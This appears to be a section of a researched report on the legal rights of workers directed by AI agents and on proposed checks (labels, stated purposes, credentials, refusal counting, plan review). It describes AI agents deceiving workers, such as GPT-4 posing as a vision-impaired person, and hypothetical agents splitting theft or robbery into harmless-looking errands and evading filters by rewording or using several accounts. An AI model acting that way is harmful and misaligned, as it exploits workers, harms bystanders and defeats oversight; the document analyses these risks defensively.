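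## What does the law let a directed worker know, refuse or contest?

Recent laws on automated management give workers new rights, but nearly all of these concern how software treats the worker, such as why an app suspended them or how it sets their pay. A worker can have all of these rights and still have no right to know what the work is for. The laws may therefore not help someone who doubts a task and wants an explanation or a safe way to refuse it.

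### What a platform owes its workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, contains some of the most detailed rules. It applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise people's work through an app. Suppose a company offers a courier fewer and fewer deliveries and then suspends her account. By her first day at the latest, the company should have told her that automated systems monitor her and make decisions about her, what data they use, and how her behaviour affects those decisions. A human must make the decision to suspend her. The company must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person with enough authority to discuss them. If she asks for a review, the company must reply in writing within two weeks. If it has infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or compensate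 her.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The directive requires platforms to disclose "the aim of the monitoring", which is the closest it comes to making them disclose the purpose of the work. The courier can therefore find out why the app tracks her phone, but not why somebody wants the parcel moved. Most couriers don't need to know the purpose of the task, but it is what matters most for the person checking a side gate.

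The directive also gives no general right to refuse a job. Its preamble says that platforms must not dismiss or suspend people for using their rights under it. Asking for an explanation should therefore be safe, but refusing a suspicious errand is not one of those rights. However, a platform that counts refusals against people must tell them so, and they can contest a resulting suspension.

Courts have sometimes gone further. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, because it cut their access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. But the law already protected riders who missed work for those reasons, and it is much less likely to protect one who does so because of a vague suspicion about a customer.

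Platforms must give workers a private channel for talking to each other and may not monitor it. This right was meant for trade unions, but it may be the most useful one for detecting a bad goal, because workers could use the channel to compare briefs if they realised they were on the same plan.

### Where the directive stops

The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Its rules on explanations and human decisions also cover many self-employed people, though the right to a review excludes some who count as businesses under another EU law. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

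It is less clear whether the directive covers a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Sites that only advertise requests or display available workers don't count as platforms. RentAHuman also handles payments, which suggests it is a platform, but a court would have to consider how much it does to match people with jobs and whether it uses automated systems to manage them. Even if the directive applies, the duties fall on the marketplace, not on the customer whose agent directs the worker. The marketplace might therefore fully explain to a worker how it ranks profiles without telling them anything about the agent that chose them.

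Employers that use an agent to manage their own staff are also outside the directive. The baristas in Stockholm work in the EU and take instructions from software, but a café is not a digital labour platform. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the risks behind these rules are not unique to platform work, and the café is a good example. The requirement for a human decision might not have changed much at Andon Market, since people there reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

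Most platform workers don't have these rights yet. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. (Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, did not include Lithuania.) Some others already had parts of the rules, but eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

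### Finding out who is asking

The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving workers a right to know that the requester is an AI. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its developers must design it so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as this rule's start date. An agent that claimed to be a person with a vision impairment, as GPT-4 did to the TaskRabbit worker, would be hard to reconcile with the rule. The rule less clearly covers an agent that only posts a listing and never talks to anybody.

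The Act also has separate rules for AI used in employment, including systems that recruit people, evaluate them, or assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that chose the gate checker by ratings would probably fall under these rules, but one that took the first person to reply might not. Employers must tell workers about such a system before using it, and people have a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

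Older rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Losing an account that provides most of someone's income is probably serious enough to qualify, while losing an eight-euro errand probably isn't. Regulators can impose large fines in such cases. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

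The GDPR also requires an organisation that collects personal data to identify itself and explain why it wants the data. This could help a worker when an anonymous requester asks for a photograph and proof of identity. But the organisation only has to explain its use of the worker's data, not the purpose of the task, so it could truthfully answer "to check that you completed the task".

### California and the ILO

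In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version in 2026. Rules from California's privacy regulator, due to apply from January 2027, require larger businesses to notify people before using software in place of human judgement for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to disclose their use of AI in such decisions.

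California gives app-based drivers a narrow right to refuse work. Under Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, ride-hailing and delivery companies that treat drivers as contractors cannot require them to accept any particular job to stay on the app. A driver with doubts about a delivery can therefore turn it down without giving a reason. In most American states, employees can sue an employer that fires them for refusing to break the law. This protection generally doesn't cover contractors, and it is of little use to someone who only suspects that a job serves a crime.

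In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists the United States among those against and the UK among the 36 that abstained. The treaty, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), covers sites that only "facilitate" work as well as those that organise it, so it fits an errand marketplace better than the EU directive does. However, it binds only countries that ratify it, and it cannot take effect until a year after the second ratification, so June 2027 at the earliest.

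The treaty entitles workers to information about automated systems, written explanations of serious decisions against them, and reviews of suspensions and withheld pay. They can also leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their own life or health in serious and imminent danger. The treaty doesn't extend this protection to a worker who fears that an errand will endanger a stranger. Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, notes that the treaty doesn't require platforms to disclose the objectives built into their systems. Even if it did, workers would probably learn only that an app aims for fast deliveries, not what a customer plans to do with the items delivered.

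| Law | Right to know that the requester is an AI | Right to know what the work is for | Right to refuse without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | No, only how the platform's own systems work | No | No, but workers can contest a resulting suspension |
| AI Act | Usually, if the AI interacts with them directly | No | No |
| GDPR | Partly, if software alone makes a serious decision about them | No, only why someone wants their data | No |
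| California's No Robo Bosses Act (vetoed) | No, only that an employer uses automated decisions | No | No |
| California's Proposition 22 | No | No | Drivers keep access to the app |
| ILO convention (not yet in force) | No, only how the platform uses automated systems | No | Only if they are in serious danger themselves |

The column is empty for understandable reasons. Customers often want privacy, businesses have trade secrets, and a courier company could hardly investigate the purpose of every parcel. Labour law also developed mainly to protect workers from their employers, rather than third parties from harm caused by the work.

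### Two errands and a bicycle

Criminal law does take account of what the work was for, but usually only after the harm is done. Suppose an agent in London pays Ana £8 to check that a side gate is unlocked and nobody is home. It then pays Ben £30 to collect a bicycle from behind the gate, falsely telling him that the family who live there have sold it. Each errand looks ordinary, but together they amount to theft.

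*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which deals mostly with UK law, analyses such cases through the doctrine of the innocent agent. An innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime, and who doesn't know the facts that make the act criminal. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder.

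Ben is in her position. He took the bicycle, but theft requires dishonesty, and he honestly believed he had the owner's permission. Ana took nothing, so she could be guilty only of helping, which would require her to know the essential facts of the crime.

She would not have to know the whole plan, however. In 1978, in a case the paper cites, the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided attackers to a pub in Northern Ireland, knowing that they were going to carry out some kind of attack but not that they would use a bomb. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as knowledge. If the agent had told Ben to cut a lock and tell the neighbours he was the owner's nephew, "I didn't ask" would be a poor defence. A worker who asks about an odd instruction and gets a convincing lie is in a better position, because the exchange is evidence of an honest belief.

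The operator's liability depends on what they told the agent to do. An operator who told it to steal bicycles is guilty, just as Saunders was, even though they acted through software. But suppose the operator runs a second-hand bicycle shop and told the agent to find cheap stock, and the agent chose theft by itself. The operator intended no crime, the workers knew of none, and the law treats the AI as property, not as a person who can be guilty. The innocent agent doctrine moves blame up the chain until it reaches a guilty person, but there is none in this case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls this a responsibility gap.

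In a harder, intermediate case, the operator asks for one crime and the agent commits another. The paper relies on a 1985 rule that a person can be liable for a further crime if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intention, so such an operator is harder to convict than the paper suggests.

The developer is even less likely to be guilty, because it had no part in this plan and will usually have built in safeguards against such requests. The paper suggests that a developer could be criminally negligent if it foresaw serious harm and did nothing, but nobody can commit theft by negligence.

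The family could instead sue for compensation. To win a negligence claim against the shop owner or the developer, they would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. This should become easier as more people learn that agents sometimes break rules to reach their goals. The developer might reply that it followed accepted industry practice, or that a user had deliberately disabled the safeguards. The paper also considers making users liable for dangerous agents even when they were not careless, as keepers of dangerous animals are.

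Ben is much easier to sue. English law can make someone who takes another person's property pay for it, even if they took it by honest mistake. Ben earned £30 but could owe the price of the bicycle, and the family would not have to prove that he was careless or that anyone could have foreseen what the agent would do.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

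One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the early blame fell on them. Ben also acted on misleading information from a system he could not check.

But the comparison is not exact. The plant's operators were there to supervise the machinery, so people could say they should have caught the fault, whereas Ben had no such duty. The knowledge requirement should also protect him from a theft conviction, so "moral crumple zone" poorly describes how criminal law is supposed to treat him.

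It better describes what may happen to Ben in practice. His face is on the neighbour's doorbell camera, and his name is on the marketplace account. If the operator used a false identity, the workers may be the only people the police can find, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that investigators would then have a strong incentive to hold them responsible. Even if Ben is never charged, he may need a lawyer, lose his account and have to pay for the bicycle.

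The term may be an even better fit for the people who review the software's decisions. When a law requires a human to approve each dismissal, a platform could give that job to a junior employee with a long queue and a few seconds per case, who then takes the blame for the software's mistakes. The Platform Work Directive tries to prevent this by requiring that the people who oversee automated decisions have the training and authority to overrule them, and by forbidding platforms to punish them for doing so.

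Some proposed reforms would make the comparison fit Ben better as well. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that workers may come to owe a duty of reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, for example by checking before they accept a huge transfer of money. That seems fair when the warning signs are obvious. The paper also proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent or carelessness, for users and workers when a risk is common knowledge. This would give workers a reason to be careful, but care would not have helped Ana, whose errand gave her nothing suspicious to find. Strict liability might also drive away the most cautious workers, who are the most likely to ask what a job is for.

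## What arrangements would help directed workers check the plan?

The law rarely requires anyone to tell workers what their work is for, but a marketplace or an operator could choose to. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, along with ways for workers to raise doubts and for other people to review what an agent asks for. Hardly anyone has tested these proposals on work that AI agents direct.

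Two plans from earlier sections are useful for comparing the proposals. In one, an agent for a second-hand bicycle shop pays Ana to check that a gate is unlocked and nobody is home, then pays Ben to collect a bicycle that the family never sold. In the other, a landlord's agent records ten smoke alarm passes by sending ten workers to the same flat.

### Saying that the requester is an AI

A worker who knows that software wrote a brief also knows that a person may never have read it. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that marketplaces label requesters accurately and show whether each listing came through the website, an API key or MCP. Showing the channel should take RentAHuman little work, since its login system already records it. The channel would also be harder to fake than a label that requesters choose, though an agent using a web browser would still look like a person.

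The evidence that a label would help is indirect. Lanz and colleagues found people less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor, so a label might lead some workers to refuse a request they already think is wrong. It would not help Ana, because her errand looks ordinary whether a person or an AI wrote it. Requesters that disclose an AI's involvement might also attract fewer applicants, which is why Luna did not disclose it in its job advertisements.

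### Stating a purpose

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested how crowd workers respond to hearing what their work is for. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to click on the centre of each cell in a set of medical images. Pay fell gradually from ten cents for the first image to a minimum of two cents. One group watched a video saying they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. The other two groups heard only about "objects of interest", and one of them also learned that the requester would throw their labels away.

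| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| No purpose, and their labels would be thrown away | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Stating a purpose led more workers to take part and to do more work, but it made no clear difference to their accuracy. Accuracy fell only among workers who thought their labels were worthless.

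The experiment measured participation and effort, but not whether workers checked the stated purpose or would have refused to work toward a bad one. The stated purpose was false. Chandler and Kapelner had made the images in Photoshop by rearranging the same 90 cells, and they posted the task under an alias. One worker told them it was "a privilege to work on something so important". Ethics boards review this kind of deception and usually require researchers to tell participants about it afterwards, but no such board reviews an agent's briefs. An agent that wants more work for its money has a reason to state an inspiring purpose even if it is false.

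Requesters have also misled crowd workers about the purpose of tasks outside experiments. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work*, describe a 2016 survey of 435 Mechanical Turk workers. One worker left a website open for what the requester called a network survey, and then started losing money from a PayPal account. Another posed for photographs of everyday activities and heard six months later that the photographs were in an art exhibition. Xia and colleagues want every task to carry a notice saying who the requester is, what data the task collects and why, and they want platforms to suspend requesters who don't do what their notice says.

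A written purpose can be useful even if it is false, because workers can compare it with what they find. If the landlord's agent had told its workers that each was testing a different flat, two workers who met at the same door would have known that something was wrong. Ben could also show the police what the agent had told him. But a purpose as vague as "property services" would commit the agent to almost nothing.

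### Naming a responsible person

Being told who wanted the information might have helped Ana more than being told why. A delivery company has an obvious reason to ask about a side gate, but it is much more suspicious for a second-hand bicycle shop to ask whether a house is empty.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that an agent's owner issue it a signed digital credential that names them both in a way others can verify and lists what the agent may do. The permission expires on a set date, and the owner can withdraw it sooner. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends preserving this chain of authority at every handoff, down to the worker who carries out the task. No handoff should pass on more authority than the person at the top meant to give.

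A valid credential would not prove that the owner approved a particular errand. The bicycle shop's agent would have a genuine one, because the owner told it to find stock. A malicious operator could use someone else's name, and some listings on RentAHuman paid people to open accounts for others to use. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that someone whose agent loses its ID can get another. Strict identity checks would make this harder, but they cost money and expose requesters who have good reasons for privacy. A marketplace could keep the requester's name on file and show workers only the type of business, which would still have given Ana a clue.

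Most of this work is still at the design stage. Tomašev and colleagues include clear roles and clarity of intent in their framework for delegation, and both would help a worker. But *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment system that leaves people in charge of what their agents spend, notes that Tomašev and colleagues left open how to build their framework.

### Reaching someone who can stop the plan

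Suppose Ben notices a child's name painted on the bicycle. He needs to tell someone other than the agent, and that person needs the power to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists the powers required: inspecting the evidence, rejecting or changing the plan, pausing it, revoking the agent's access and restoring a safe state. The person also has to hear from Ben before he hands the bicycle over, because after that a report can only help to get it back.

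The right person to call depends on what has gone wrong. If the shop's owner runs the agent, the owner would probably be horrified and switch it off, but if a burglar runs it, the call would reveal that Ben is suspicious. Ben can't tell who runs the agent, so the safest first contact is probably the marketplace, which can pause the job before contacting the operator. The marketplace also has to supply the phone number, because an agent could put its own number in the brief and pretend to be the manager when Ben calls.

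In the survey by Xia and colleagues, one worker reported that a task had infected his computer. Amazon dealt with it, but by then he had lost three days and about $225 to a 50-cent job. Another worker contacted a requester through Amazon's form and found that it had given the requester his real email address. A third had heard of a requester who used a worker's email address to find and harass that worker on social media. Workers will be more willing to report a requester if the requester can't identify them.

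Investigating reports takes time. In the earlier invented example, 208 of 10,000 workers saw something suspicious, and only ten of those were working on bad plans. If all 208 reported it, investigators would look into about 20 harmless plans for every bad one. At ten minutes a report, finding the ten bad plans would take about 35 hours, which seems worthwhile if the plans are burglaries. Investigators would still miss the other 90 bad plans, whose workers saw nothing odd.

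Developers have built parts of such a channel, but for the people who use agents. MCP lets software pause to request information from a user, and Agent2Agent, a standard for passing tasks between agents, can mark a task as waiting for someone's input. A research prototype called Magentic-UI lets people plan with agents and approve risky actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* found no general standard for agents that recruit and pay people, let alone one that lets those people stop the work.

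### Refusing without a penalty

Workers have little reason to act on a weak suspicion if refusing a job lowers their rating. A marketplace could let them decline a job without affecting their rating by ticking a box that says they have concerns about its purpose. California's app-based drivers can already turn down jobs without losing access to the app, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do so to avoid harmful jobs.

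A protected refusal helps the worker but does little for anyone else, since the agent can ask the next person. Refusals become much more useful if the marketplace counts them across the whole plan. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that 18% of workers refuse a piece of a bad plan and 2% refuse a piece of a good one. If the marketplace paused every ten-piece plan at its second refusal, it would pause about 62% of bad plans and 2% of good ones. If one plan in 100 were bad, investigators would look into about three harmless plans for every bad one, a far better ratio than they would get from single reports.

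This works only if the marketplace knows which pieces belong together. An agent could hide the connection by using several accounts, or reword the brief after the first refusal. Some workers would also tick the box to get out of dull jobs, so the real figure for good plans might be well above 2%.

### Letting workers compare pieces

Workers who compare briefs can find patterns that no single brief contains, such as the repeated flat number. Outside researchers, not Amazon, built Turkopticon, but Xia and colleagues suggest that platforms provide such features themselves. Chandler and Kapelner advise researchers to collect all their data before telling workers about a deception, because workers talk to each other and could spoil the experiment. Their advice unintentionally gives a reason to think that this would work.

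An open forum could also help criminals. To find Ben, Ana might have to post that a house was empty and its gate unlocked. A private group for everyone working for the same operator would be safer, though an agent with two accounts could keep Ana and Ben in separate groups. An agent could join the discussion posing as a worker and say that its job had gone fine. Reading other people's briefs also takes unpaid time.

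### Screening one listing at a time

Marketplaces themselves could also look for bad plans. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and applied them to the 303 listings they collected from RentAHuman.

| What the rule looks for | Listings flagged |
|---|---|
| Many places at a low price | 35 |
| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 |
| Requests to create accounts | 8 |
| Paid follows on social media | 5 |
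| Shared passwords | 4 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 |
| Help with security codes | 1 |

The rules flagged 52 different listings, some for breaking more than one rule. The study counts 51 of them as abusive and one as a false alarm. This is good evidence that RentAHuman could have caught some crude abuse in February with simple rules, such as a listing that asks for 100 new accounts with a shared password.

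It is much weaker evidence of how well the rules would do on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after deciding which listings were abusive. They chose this order to keep the rules from influencing their labels, but it also let them fit the rules to abuse they had already seen. They also re-examined two borderline listings that the rules had flagged, decided that both were abusive, and did not count obvious spam as a false alarm. If only the 35 listings in the study's abuse classes were really abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms.

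Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a requester could avoid the rules by rewording a listing or splitting a large job into small ones. A plan divided among several workers might never trigger the rules. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical agent that prepares a bank robbery by hiring different people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach its user to pick locks. Each task is legal, and a rule that blocked them would also block many people who are moving house or learning to pick locks as a hobby. RentAHuman suggests hiring someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package, and either task could be part of an honest plan or a theft.

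### Reviewing all the pieces together

Someone who saw both briefs would notice that Ana and Ben were going to the same address, one to find out whether anyone was home and the other to take something away. A simple program could find the repeated smoke alarm test by comparing addresses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that filters for these marketplaces must reason about combinations of harmless-looking steps, and lists this as a problem for future research. There seems to be no published test of such a filter on plans that use hired people.

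One difficulty is knowing which listings to compare. The 303 listings make 45,753 possible pairs, most of them unrelated, while the busiest account's 20 listings make only 190. Reliable information about who is behind each listing would therefore help reviewers narrow their comparisons, even if workers never saw it.

A marketplace can also check only the jobs posted on its own site, not those an agent posts elsewhere or the steps that software carries out. The operator can see more, since the agent's logs should contain the whole plan, and Andon Labs does read the logs from its shop. But people miss things when they review a lot of material, and someone who approves every action may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. Someone who approves only an outline won't see a wrong address in one brief. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that it is often unclear in advance which actions need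 review, since an email can be routine or can leak a company's secrets.

Another AI system could read every brief without losing focus, but it may make the same mistake as the agent if it has the same misleading information. For example, a reviewer that saw only the landlord's list of ten passes would find nothing wrong with it.

Privacy is a legitimate reason to withhold context from workers. Someone typing up one field of a medical form doesn't need the patient's name, and a family on holiday wouldn't want every courier to know when they are coming back. A reviewer bound to confidentiality could check the full plan on the workers' behalf, but the workers would have to trust that the review was done, and done well.

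The review would also create a new risk, because whoever holds all the pieces can learn a lot about the people in them. One worker in the survey by Xia and colleagues said of requesters' scattered questions, "add them up and someone knows you better than your wife." A marketplace that stored every photograph and address to catch burglars would also hold information that could be used to plan burglaries.

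### Whose job should this be?

The strongest objection to relying on workers is that people paid by the piece are poorly placed to oversee a plan. Xia and colleagues find it ironic that Mechanical Turk relies so heavily on workers to detect bad tasks, since they are the weaker party and often have to do a task to find out what it is for. Checking also lowers workers' hourly pay. If the gate question pays $8 and takes 20 minutes, ten minutes of checking cuts that pay from $24 to $16. An operator could even excuse a bad plan by saying that Ben had every chance to object.

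Operators and platforms have more information and more power than workers do. The operator chose to use an agent and can switch it off, and the marketplace can block an account. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore assign several of their proposed defences to operators and platforms, including limits on how fast an agent can post and a requirement that a person approve risky listings. They also propose that the software connecting agents to marketplaces require a person's approval before an agent can hire anyone for certain kinds of work. That check could catch an agent acting against its operator's wishes, but it wouldn't stop a malicious operator, who would approve the listing.

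The worker, however, may be the only person present when the act is done. The operator might be asleep, and the marketplace's reviewer has only read a brief about collecting a bicycle that somebody has sold. Only Ben sees the child's name on the frame, or hears the neighbour say that the family is away and would never sell it. No log will contain that information unless he reports it. The operator may also have the bad goal, and a marketplace that earns money from requesters has some reason not to check their requests too closely.

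The objection is right that operators and platforms should have the duty to check. They can see more of the plan and profit from it, so they should pay for the review and be held responsible for its failures. Ben should still have a phone number to call, and his rating shouldn't drop if he leaves the bicycle where it is. He can then report a problem or refuse a task when he happens to notice something, without being blamed when he doesn't. Neither Ana nor any single smoke alarm tester had anything to notice, so protecting people from plans like these depends mostly on someone else looking at the separate tasks together.
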